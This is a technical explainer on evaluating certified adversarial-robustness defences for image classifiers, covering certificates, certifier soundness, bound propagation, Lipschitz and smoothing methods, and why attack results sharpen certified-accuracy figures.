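# Evaluating certified robustness defences without running attacks: what certified accuracy leaves untested

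## What a robustness certificate says and how it is computed

A certified defence is a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, can alter its answer. The guarantee is meant to protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The standard case is a neural network that classifies images, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can produce a wrong answer. Papers on certified defences usually sum up their results in one number, certified accuracy, and many run no attacks. To judge that number, a reader needs to know what a certificate covers and how a program computes it.

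### Attacks and the threat model

The network takes an image as a list x of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, and returns a score for every class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The threat model defines what the attacker may do, and therefore which altered images count as adversarial examples. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a threat model should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most work on certificates, the attacker's goal is any wrong answer, and the attacker knows everything about the network. A perturbation budget ε limits the attacker's capability, so the attacker may submit any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change.

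The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1000 pixels by 8. A value of ε therefore means very little unless the norm is stated. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but the budgets are precise enough to compute with.

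The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the true label y. For an ℓ∞ budget, each step is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

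The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to within that limit. After tens or hundreds of steps, the attacker checks the network's prediction, and usually repeats the attack from several random starting points.

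PGD can prove that a network is not robust on an input by finding an adversarial example, but one may still exist when PGD finds none. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network still classifies a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, at ε = 0.1. Exhaustive search within the same ε found a version that the network classifies as a two.

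Certificates arose because this kind of failure kept happening to whole defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine uncertified defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, which stops PGD without removing the adversarial examples. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. As the paper points out, an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) aimed to end this arms race with a proof. For a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it proved that no attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 could push the test error above 35%. Concurrent work, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial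 Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017), lowered that bound to 5.8% with a deeper network.

### The certificate

A certificate for a classifier f at an input x, with certified radius R, is the statement

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R, f(x′) = f(x),

together with a proof of it. The words "for every" carry all the weight. They cover inputs that no known attack would ever reach, and they make the statement easy to refute, since a single x′ inside the radius with a different answer (a violation) shows that it is false.

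A certificate applies to only one input x. As Carlini and colleagues stress, certificates for a thousand test images prove nothing about the next image. A certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays constant around x, not that the answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, so every input gets a certificate even though most of the answers are wrong. An image that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate. Certified accuracy therefore counts a test input only if the classifier gets it right and the certificate reaches at least ε.

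The program that computes certificates is called the certifier. It is sound if it never certifies an input whose classification an attacker can change within the radius, and complete if it certifies every input that is robust. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) applies the same terms to the radius itself, calling R sound if no x′ within R changes the answer, and complete if every larger radius contains some x′ that does. Neither property is enough alone, because a certifier that rejects every input is sound and one that certifies every input is complete. Incompleteness lowers a defence's certified accuracy, but unsoundness is worse because it makes the figure untrustworthy.

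Some certifiers are both sound and complete, but they are slow. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time of every known method grows exponentially with network size. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that hard cases often cannot be solved within a reasonable computing budget. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a looser method when time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. A time limit makes a complete certifier incomplete, but it stays sound as long as every undecided input is counted as uncertified.

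### Three ways to compute a certificate

Let the margin m(x) be the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. The network answers correctly throughout the ball of radius ε around x exactly when the smallest margin in that ball is above zero. An attack gives an upper bound on this minimum, because the margin at any point it tries in the ball is at least as large. Bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds compute a provable lower bound on the minimum and certify the input if that bound is positive. Randomised smoothing changes the classifier itself.

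**Bound propagation** carries a lower and an upper bound for every value through the network, layer by layer. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, and Gowal and colleagues give its rules. The interval for each input number is [x − ε, x + ε]. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds b, write each interval as a centre μ and a half-width r. Then

μ_new = Wμ + b and r_new = |W| r,

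where |W| is W with every entry made positive. An increasing function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero, simply applies to both ends of the interval.

Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden unit h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and margin h − 0.1, and is evaluated at the point (1, 1). With ε = 0.25, the value inside the ReLU has centre 1 and half-width 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.75, so it lies in [0.25, 1.75]. The ReLU does not change this interval, so the margin is at least 0.15 and the certificate holds. With ε = 0.35, the interval becomes [−0.05, 2.05], the ReLU turns it into [0, 2.05], and the lower bound on the margin drops to −0.1. The certificate is correctly refused, because the margin is −0.1 at the point (0.65, 1.35).

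As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, a certifier is sound if it allows for every combination of values that a real input can produce, even if it also allows for some that no real input produces. The fewer of these extra combinations it includes, the tighter its bounds. Wong and Kolter's method includes fewer than interval bounds do. When a ReLU's input ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, their method encloses the ReLU's graph in a triangle whose upper edge is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Unlike interval bounds, the resulting bounds account for how values vary together.

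One incorrect linear bound is enough to break containment. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) documents this error in version 0.7.0 of auto_LiRPA, a library for bound propagation. To bound x² from above, the library should use the chord between the two ends of the interval. On intervals that do not contain zero, a default setting replaced the chord with the tangent at the midpoint, which lies below the curve. For x in [0.5, 1.5], the resulting upper bound is 2.0, while x² reaches 2.25. If a network's margin is 2.1 − x², the library computes a lower bound of 0.1 and certifies the network, although the margin at x = 1.5 is −0.15. The bound was wrong on 36 of 60 random boxes.

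A certificate is valid if a sound certifier computes it, even if the network was trained on an unsound estimate of the worst-case loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) observe in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that recent training methods often minimise such an estimate because networks trained that way score better.

**A Lipschitz bound** is an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the margin between the true class and each rival can change by at most K per unit of distance, an attacker with budget ε can lower it by at most Kε. The input is certified if

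m(x) > K · ε, which gives the radius R = m(x) / K.

The known quantity is usually a bound L on the whole vector of scores, in the ℓ2 norm. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves that K = √2 · L then suffices. If an attacker can change the scores by a vector of length Lε, the most damaging change takes Lε/√2 from the true class and adds Lε/√2 to the rival, which reduces the margin by √2 · Lε. Suppose the true class scores 2.0, the runner-up scores 0.6, and L = 1. The margin is 1.4 and the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. Omitting the √2 would give a radius of 1.4, which the theorem does not support. The paper also gives a sharper version for each pair of classes, which multiplies the bound for everything before the last layer by the distance between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix.

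Multiplying bounds on each layer's Lipschitz constant gives L. This takes little compute, but the result is often very loose. For an ordinarily trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that it was about forty times the network's actual Lipschitz constant. Newer designs avoid most of this looseness by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with orthogonal layers, which preserve distances. The certificate then depends on the layers actually being orthogonal. Lai and colleagues found that an earlier construction, which reaches orthogonality by repeated approximation, could lose it for numerical reasons even in 64-bit arithmetic.

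**Randomised smoothing** replaces a base classifier f by a smoothed classifier g, whose answer at x is the class that f picks most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x. Cohen and colleagues prove that g's answer is constant within the ℓ2 radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p), for p > 1/2,

where p is a lower bound on the top class's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

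A one-dimensional example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose f returns A for every number below 0.64 and B for every number above it, and x is 0. Noise with σ = 0.5 stays below 0.64 in 90% of draws, so p = 0.9, and the distance from x to the boundary equals the radius in the formula. Cohen and colleagues show that a straight boundary is the worst case among all base classifiers with the same vote share, so the theorem holds regardless of how f works internally. The guarantee applies only to g, and f may be as easy to fool as before. Nobody can compute a neural network's vote share exactly, so a program estimates p from random samples, and each certificate holds only with a stated high probability.

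### A robust input that goes uncertified

Consider a network with one input x whose margin is

m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x),

where two separate hidden units happen to compute the same thing. The margin equals 1 for every x, and no attack of any size can succeed. Now let x range over [−1.5, 1.5]. Interval bound propagation gives each ReLU the range [0, 1.5]. It then combines the smallest value of the first with the largest value of the second and reports that the margin is at least 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The number is true as a lower bound, since 1 is indeed above −0.5. It is also not positive, so a perfectly robust input goes without a certificate. The trouble is that the first ReLU can be 0 and the second 1.5, but never for the same x.

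The other methods give different results on the same margin. The Lipschitz column below uses the sum of the Lipschitz constants of the two ReLU terms, 1 + 1 = 2. The linear relaxation is Wong and Kolter's triangle relaxation.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin over [−1.5, 1.5] | Certifies x = 0 for |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, summed | 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −2 | ε below 0.5 |
| Interval bounds | −0.5 | ε below 1 |
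| Linear relaxation | 0.25 | ε below 2 |
| Exact calculation | 1 | every ε |

The certifiers in all four rows are sound, but their results for the same network vary widely. A certified radius therefore depends on both the network and the certifier, and a small radius may be due to a weak proof as easily as to a weak network.

Two remedies take little computation in this example. If both terms depend on the same hidden unit, the last-layer trick of Gowal and colleagues merges the final layer with the margin before computing bounds, so the two coefficients cancel to zero. If the terms depend on separate units, one can split the range into pieces. On [−1.5, 0], [0, 0.75] and [0.75, 1.5], interval bounds give margins of at least 1, 0.25 and 0.25. All are positive, so the whole range is certified. Complete certifiers work on this principle, known as branch and bound, and can be slow because a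 real network can require many pieces.

### Four accuracies in order

Four accuracy measures apply to a given set of test inputs, classifier, norm and budget ε. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right when they are unchanged. Attack accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack; many papers call this adversarial or robust accuracy. True robust accuracy is the share it gets right for every x′ within ε of the original input; this share usually can't be computed. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier gets right and the certifier certifies at ε.

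The four stand in a fixed order, and the argument runs input by input. If an input is correctly classified and a sound certifier certifies it, then every x′ within ε receives the right answer, so the input counts towards true robust accuracy. If every x′ receives the right answer, then so does whichever x′ the attack produces, and the input counts towards attack accuracy. If the input survives the attack, the classifier must also have been right on the unchanged x, because evaluators count an input that was wrong from the start as a failure. Taking shares over the test set gives

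certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

A better certifier raises certified accuracy. A stronger attack lowers attack accuracy, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes. Both narrow the range that contains the true robust accuracy, but the width of that range varies greatly between networks. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of training methods for certified networks, reports two examples on MNIST at ε = 0.1. A network trained for certification had an attack accuracy of 98.58% and a certified accuracy of 98.52%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.06 percentage points. Another network, trained on adversarial examples, had a slightly higher attack accuracy, 98.95%, but a certified accuracy of almost zero. The second network may be the more robust of the two, but these figures are not enough to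 tell.

The order may not hold if the figures refer to different budgets, norms or test inputs, or if the attack goes outside the threat model. If the certifier is unsound, the first inequality is no longer guaranteed, but the other two still hold because they don't depend on the certifier. A certified accuracy above the attack accuracy therefore proves that there is an error somewhere, provided that the two figures are comparable.

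A certified accuracy below the accuracy measured under attack does not show that the certifier is sound. Suppose that 65 of 100 test inputs are truly robust, and that an unsound certifier approves 60 inputs, five of them falsely. It misses ten robust inputs and wrongly approves only five others, so its certified accuracy of 60% is below the true 65% and below the accuracy any attack would show. The totals look right, so only a check of individual inputs could find the five false certificates.

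## Why many papers report certified accuracy and no attacks

Checking individual inputs requires attack results for those inputs, and many papers on certified defences contain none. Certified training means training a network so that a certifier can prove more about it. Kaulen and colleagues observe that researchers generally judge a certified training method by its clean and certified accuracy. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on Lipschitz networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) measure a network by the share of inputs it classifies both correctly and robustly, and note that the rest of the literature does the same.

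### What recent papers report

Individual papers differ more than these statements suggest. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack for every network in its main tables. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD. *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) reports PGD accuracy next to certified accuracy. By contrast, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports only clean and certified accuracy for its Lipschitz networks, which have up to two billion parameters. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which certifies networks that label every pixel of an image, uses attacks more narrowly, to test how tight its Lipschitz bounds are.

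The table below covers seven papers from 2025 and 2026. Six are among the top results of preprint searches on interval-bound training and Lipschitz networks. The seventh, by Lai and colleagues, was added deliberately. The sample is small and contains nothing on randomised smoothing, so it can show that practice varies but not how common each practice is. A dash means unknown.

| Paper | Method | Attack results | Attack | Code |
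|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma | Bound propagation | In the main tables | AutoAttack | Code and sample models |
| Kaulen and colleagues | Bound propagation | None in the main results | None | Code |
| *Quantum Interval Bound Propagation for Certified Training of Quantum Neural Networks* | Bound propagation | Beside certified accuracy | PGD | – |
| *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* | Bound propagation | On 100 documents | Substitutions in the text | – |
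| Hu and colleagues | Lipschitz bound | None | None | Paper refers to a release |
| Lai and colleagues | Lipschitz bound | In an appendix | – | – |
| *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* | Lipschitz bound | As a test of tightness | – | – |

Even when a paper reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, the two may be measured on different inputs. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* attacks 100 documents but certifies 1,000, and warns that the attack figure can therefore fall below the certified one. In one of De Palma's comparisons, a network has a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.30%. The certified figure covers only the first 500 test images, so the gap does not prove an error, as it would if both figures covered the same images.

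Researchers who report no attack accuracy have often run attacks anyway. Two of the four main training methods that Kaulen and colleagues compare use PGD inside the training loop. Verifiers, the certifiers that decide whether a given network is robust at a given input, often try an attack first, because finding an adversarial example makes a proof unnecessary. In one experiment, De Palma takes the attack accuracy directly from the verifier's built-in attacks. A verifier with a time limit therefore sorts correctly classified inputs into certified, successfully attacked and undecided. A paper that reports only the certified share combines the last two groups, although the verifier has already separated them.

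### A true certificate covers every attack

The simplest reason for omitting attacks is that if a certificate is true, no attack within its radius can succeed, so the result of running one is known in advance. Cullen and colleagues similarly explain that certified guarantees do not depend on any particular attack.

This reasoning is correct for inputs with true certificates, but a test set also contains inputs that the classifier gets right and the certifier can't certify. On ImageNet, the largest network of Hu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The network therefore classifies 18.6% of the images correctly without a certificate, and an attacker may be able to change the answer on all, some or none of them. Running an attack would at least identify some of the vulnerable ones.

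The argument also assumes that the certificate holds for the network as a computer has trained and stored it, but that network may not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. For example, the certificate for Hu and colleagues' networks requires orthogonal weight matrices. Each training step should keep a matrix orthogonal by multiplying it by a matrix exponential that is also orthogonal. To save time, Hu and colleagues usually replace the exponential with the first few terms of its series. They acknowledge that this introduces small errors which break exact orthogonality and can accumulate, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) they move every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

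A small leftover error would matter because the Lipschitz bounds of the layers multiply. Each of the network's 32 blocks applies three of these matrices, 96 in all. Suppose, for illustration, that each could stretch a distance by 0.1% more than the theorem allows. The bound for the whole network would then be 1.001⁹⁶, or about 1.10, instead of 1, and the radii that the theorem supports would be about 9% smaller than the reported ones. Nothing suggests that these networks have such an error, but the proof on paper can't rule it out. Measuring the largest stretch of each stored matrix would be a more direct check than an attack.

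### The poor record of attack evaluations

Researchers also have good grounds for distrusting attack results. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers had quickly found errors or gaps in the evaluations of most proposed defences. They say attacks very often fail only because someone has applied them wrongly. No single attack is strongest against every network, and standard settings may not suit a new design. They also caution that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that accuracy under attack, unlike certified accuracy, depends on when someone measures it, since a better attack may appear later.

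All of these failures make a defence look more robust than it is, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist. This is a serious fault when attack accuracy is the only evidence for a defence, as it is for uncertified ones. For a certified defence, the attack is instead used to look for violations of the certificate. A weak attack may miss a violation, but it can't create a false one. For an ordinary deterministic network, anyone can confirm a violation by measuring the size of the change and running the classifier on the two images.

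The poor record is therefore a reason not to treat a failed attack as proof, but it is a weak reason to skip attacks altogether. Carlini and colleagues conclude from the same history that researchers should try as hard as they can to show that their own defence doesn't work.

### Rankings by certified accuracy

A less principled reason is that attack results don't improve a method's place in the comparison tables. Hu and colleagues compare ten networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, by clean accuracy and by certified accuracy at three budgets, with the best figures in bold. *LDLT $\mathcal{L}$-Lipschitz Network* (2025) ranks six methods by their average certified accuracy at each of four budgets and applies significance tests to the ranks. To count as progress, a new method has to appear in these tables, which have no column for accuracy under attack.

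This explains the practice but hardly justifies it. It makes attacks more desirable, because an error that certifies too many inputs moves a method up the table, and researchers have little motive to look for it. They have a strong motive to look for errors that certify too few, since those move the method down. Errors can also spread, because tables often reuse published figures. Hu and colleagues, for example, take their figures for several rival methods from the paper by Lai and colleagues. This is normal and saves a lot of computing, but one false figure could become the baseline for several later papers.

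Even researchers who object to such conventions find them hard to abandon. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers in certified training seem to commonly tune their settings on the test set. They call this practice clearly problematic, but followed it in their main experiments so that others could compare the results. When they instead tuned on separate validation images for CIFAR-10, the trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy were always worse. De Palma's tables suggest that adding attack accuracy would be much easier than changing how settings are tuned, because it takes one more column and keeps the results comparable with earlier work.

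### What an attack costs

The amount of computation required is a plausible reason to skip attacks on a smoothed classifier. The classifier takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, and to change that vote, an attack has to estimate a gradient from many noise draws at each step. With 100 steps and 128 draws per step, the attack needs 12,800 forward passes to compute the network's scores and 12,800 backward passes to compute the gradients.

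A usual smoothing certificate, by comparison, takes 100,000 forward passes, the number that Cohen and colleagues used. A backward pass costs roughly as much as two forward passes, so the attack costs about as much as

12,800 × 3 = 38,400 forward passes,

or 38% of the cost of the certificate. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images because certification is so slow. On those 500 images, certification takes 50 million forward passes, and the attack would add the equivalent of 19 million.

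The result depends on the settings. With ten random restarts, the attack would take 3.8 times as much compute as the certificate. Hu and colleagues put the usual number of forward passes per certificate lower, at thousands to tens of thousands, and with 10,000 passes even a single run of the attack would take 3.8 times as much compute as the certificate. So a thorough attack on a smoothed classifier can require a lot of compute, but anyone with enough compute for the usual certificates can also run a basic one.

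The ratio of attack computation to certification computation is far higher for Lipschitz networks, because certification takes so little. Brau and colleagues report that it needs only a single forward pass. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier that takes about 8 milliseconds per output on a laptop, whatever the size of the network, once it has computed the Lipschitz bounds. A 100-step PGD attack takes about 300 times as much computation as one forward pass, but the total is still small. Hu and colleagues report that one epoch of training on ImageNet, about 1.28 million images, takes 17.8 minutes for their two-billion-parameter network on a machine with eight H100 processors. Attacking all 50,000 validation images for 100 steps requires five million forward and backward passes, the same number as 3.9 epochs of training.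 If an attack step takes as long as a training step, the attack would take about 70 minutes.

With complete verification, by contrast, an attack takes negligible compute compared with certification. Kaulen and colleagues allowed their verifier up to 1,000 seconds per input. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, verification took 1,311 hours for the networks from one training method and 1,585 hours for those from another. A 100-step attack on the 10,000 test images requires a million forward and backward passes per network, as many as 20 epochs of ordinary training.

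Labour may be a better excuse than computing time for leaving out attacks. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that examined the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them. An outsider without a certified defence's code and trained model would have to do the same rebuilding before attacking it. The excuse is weakest for the people who built the defence, because they already have both.

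### What the 2019 guidance says

Carlini and colleagues wrote the best-known advice on evaluating defences, and a reader could easily take it as permission to leave attacks out. They call provable methods preferable to purely heuristic ones, which rely on attacks and other tests without a proof. They also state that all of their advice concerns heuristic evaluations, apart from one short subsection on provable methods, so the long checklist of attacks isn't addressed to someone who has a certificate.

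But the guidance doesn't say that certified defences need no attacks. It says that a proven lower bound guarantees that robustness will never fall below that level "if the proof is correct", and it gives no procedure for checking the proof. Much of the general advice still applies to certified defences. Carlini and colleagues ask for source code and the exact model used in the paper, since even careful evaluations can have subtle flaws. They also recommend comparing attacks example by example instead of by average. Comparing certificates with attacks in the same way would expose false certificates that plausible totals hide.

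Six years later, Cullen and colleagues still listed the lack of clear criteria for judging certification schemes among the field's main gaps. Beyond missing attacks, they worry that people who deploy a certified model will read the word "guarantee" as a promise of security and drop other protections.

### Ending the cycle of attack and repair

Mangal and colleagues make the best case for relying on certificates. They argue that certificates can end the cycle in which a new attack breaks each defence and a repaired version follows, because a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. If an evaluation had to include the latest attacks, it would go out of date whenever new ones appeared, and certified defences would lose one of their main advantages.

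Mangal and colleagues turn this into a theorem about accuracy on new inputs. Let F be the classifier and F* the true labelling, and let an attacker add any change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε to an input x. The theorem assumes that inputs from different classes lie at least 2ε apart and that a change of size ε never alters the true label. Then

accuracy under attack = P[F(x + δ) = F*(x)]
≥ P[F gives the answer F*(x) everywhere within ε of x]
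≥ P[F(x) = F*(x) and the certifier certifies x].

The equality holds because the true label stays the same. The two inequalities are the same as those between accuracies on a test set, but here they cover all the inputs that might occur. An attacker within the budget therefore cannot push accuracy below the certified accuracy, which is the last line.

A test set gives only an estimate of this floor. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to be from the true value. With 10,000 test inputs, the measured certified accuracy has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the true value by more than 1.5 percentage points. With 500 inputs, the margin is 6.8 points. These margins don't apply directly if researchers used the test inputs to choose or tune the network.

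The argument also extends to a model in use, which can run the certifier on each input and abstain if the certificate fails. Mangal and colleagues prove that, if the model does answer, an attacker within the budget has not changed its answer. Their theorem requires the certified radius to be at least as large as the attacker's budget. Cullen and colleagues observe that adversarial examples can receive certificates too, which is consistent with the theorem because those certificates can have a smaller radius. Suppose an attacker makes a change of size 0.8 and the altered image has a certified radius of 0.3. The certificate may be true, but the original image lies outside that radius and may have had a different answer.

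Both theorems also hold only if the certifier is sound; in the first, the last inequality depends on it. Mangal and colleagues state that they assume soundness throughout. This is reasonable in a paper about what certification can achieve, but an evaluation concerns a particular program, which can be unsound, as the faulty bound in auto_LiRPA shows. When that happens, the cycle of attack and repair starts again, this time with attacks on the certifier.

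## Reading a certified accuracy figure: what attack results would add

If the certifier is sound, attacks aren't needed to look for false certificates, but running one on the same images can still lower the upper limit on true robust accuracy. It also splits the images without a certificate into groups that call for different responses.

### A test set of 1,000 images

In an invented test set of 1,000 images, the classifier gets 780 right. Of those, 640 survive an attack at budget ε, and the certifier certifies 530 at the same ε. All 530 are among the 640 because their certificates are true. Every image therefore belongs to one of four groups.

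| Group | Images | Calculation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 530 | certified | A proof that no attack within ε works |
| Undecided | 110 | 640 − 530 | No proof and no adversarial example |
| Broken | 140 | 780 − 640 | An adversarial example |
| Wrong from the start | 220 | 1,000 − 780 | An error on the unchanged image |

True robust accuracy lies between 53% and 64%, depending on how many of the undecided images are robust.

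Without the attack, the paper reports only a clean accuracy of 78% and a certified accuracy of 53%, which leaves 250 images that the classifier gets right without a certificate. Readers can't tell that the attack would break 140 of these and leave 110 undecided, so as far as they know, true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 53% to 78%.

Two different networks could produce the same pair of figures. On one, an attack might break 245 of the 250 images, which would put true robust accuracy between 53% and 53.5%. A better certifier would barely raise certified accuracy there, so any real improvement would have to come from a better network. On the other, a strong attack might break only five images. That network's true robust accuracy may be far higher than its certified accuracy, and the priority would be to improve the certifier.

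### Loose bounds and weak attacks

Every undecided image is either robust or vulnerable. If it is robust, the certifier's bounds were too loose to prove it, or the certifier ran out of time. If it is vulnerable, the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example. The size of the undecided band doesn't show which of these happened, but more computation on those images can.

In the invented example, suppose a tighter verifier certifies 70 of the 110 undecided images and a stronger attack breaks 25. Only 15 remain undecided, so true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 61.5%. Loose bounds caused most of the original uncertainty. A complete verifier, if it finishes, either proves that an image is robust or finds an adversarial example.

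*CTBENCH* shows how much of a real band can come from loose bounds. It trained six networks on CIFAR-10 with different certified training methods and ran three certifiers on each, at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The first certifier used interval bounds, the second added linear bounds, and the third was MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Branch and bound | Attack accuracy |
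|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

IBP trains on interval bounds alone, and CROWN-IBP also uses linear bounds. The other four methods combine interval bounds with PGD attacks; MTL-IBP, for example, takes a weighted average of the two losses. Verifying the MTL-IBP network with interval bounds leaves an undecided band of 67.1 percentage points. Branch and bound reduces the band to 3.3 points for the same network.

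The ranking of the six methods also depends on the certifier. Interval bounds put IBP first and MTL-IBP last, while branch and bound and attack accuracy both give exactly the opposite order. A reader who saw only the interval-bound column, where MTL-IBP scores 0.62%, would probably conclude that it had produced a useless network. The network's attack accuracy of 67.69% would have been a clear warning against that conclusion.

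Weak attacks overstate robustness by a smaller amount in these papers, but the effect is easy to find. De Palma's adversarially trained network for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, has an accuracy of 36.07% under 40 steps of PGD and 34.17% under AutoAttack. Using only PGD would have counted about 190 more images in every 10,000 as correctly classified under attack.

Once a verifier is strong, replacing it with another of the same kind changes little. *CTBENCH* compared MN-BaB with OVAL, a second branch-and-bound verifier, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Both certified the same 6,436 images, neither certified 3,549, and their results differed on only 15. Only an adversarial example can show that an uncertified image is vulnerable, since the two verifiers work on the same principles and may fail to certify the same robust images.

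Certified training tends to narrow the band, and *CTBENCH* suggests this is because it leaves fewer unstable ReLU units. A unit is unstable if it is on for some inputs within the budget and off for others. Having fewer of them should make proofs easier, because branch and bound splits the problem at unstable units. Having fewer of them should also make attacks more effective, because unstable units break the loss surface into many pieces, which makes it harder for a gradient attack to find the worst input. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable units as EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training.

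### The undecided band in published results

*CTBENCH* reports clean, attack and certified accuracy for eight training methods, so its results can be sorted into the same four groups as the invented test set. For each setting, the table below lists the method with the highest certified accuracy, followed by EDAC. The figures are percentages of the test images.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | Proved | Undecided | Broken | Wrong from the start |
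|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | TAPS | 93.95 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 1.44 |
| | EDAC | ≈0 | 95.02 | 4.49 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 3.28 | 11.13 | 21.18 |
| | EDAC | ≈0 | 72.42 | 16.76 | 10.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.41 | 0.61 | 18.26 | 45.72 |
| | EDAC | ≈0 | 42.48 | 36.47 | 21.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 27.73 | 0.76 | 7.48 | 64.03 |
| | EDAC | ≈0 | 33.16 | 13.63 | 53.21 |

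For the networks from certified training, the band is under one percentage point in three settings and 3.3 points in the fourth. The attack breaks most of the correct but uncertified images, including 77% of them on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 97% at 8/255. With a strong verifier, certified accuracy on such networks is therefore close to true robust accuracy, and the attack changes the estimate very little. But confirming this requires an attack, and the result doesn't carry over to a looser certifier or another kind of network.

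The EDAC rows are much less informative, because almost every image that survives the attack is undecided. Even the "≈0" is poorly supported, because *CTBENCH* tried to certify only the first ten images for each adversarially trained network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and certified none. De Palma ran a verifier on 500 images for similar networks and certified 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet. If 17.4% of a network's images are certifiable, ten random images will all fail about 15% of the time.

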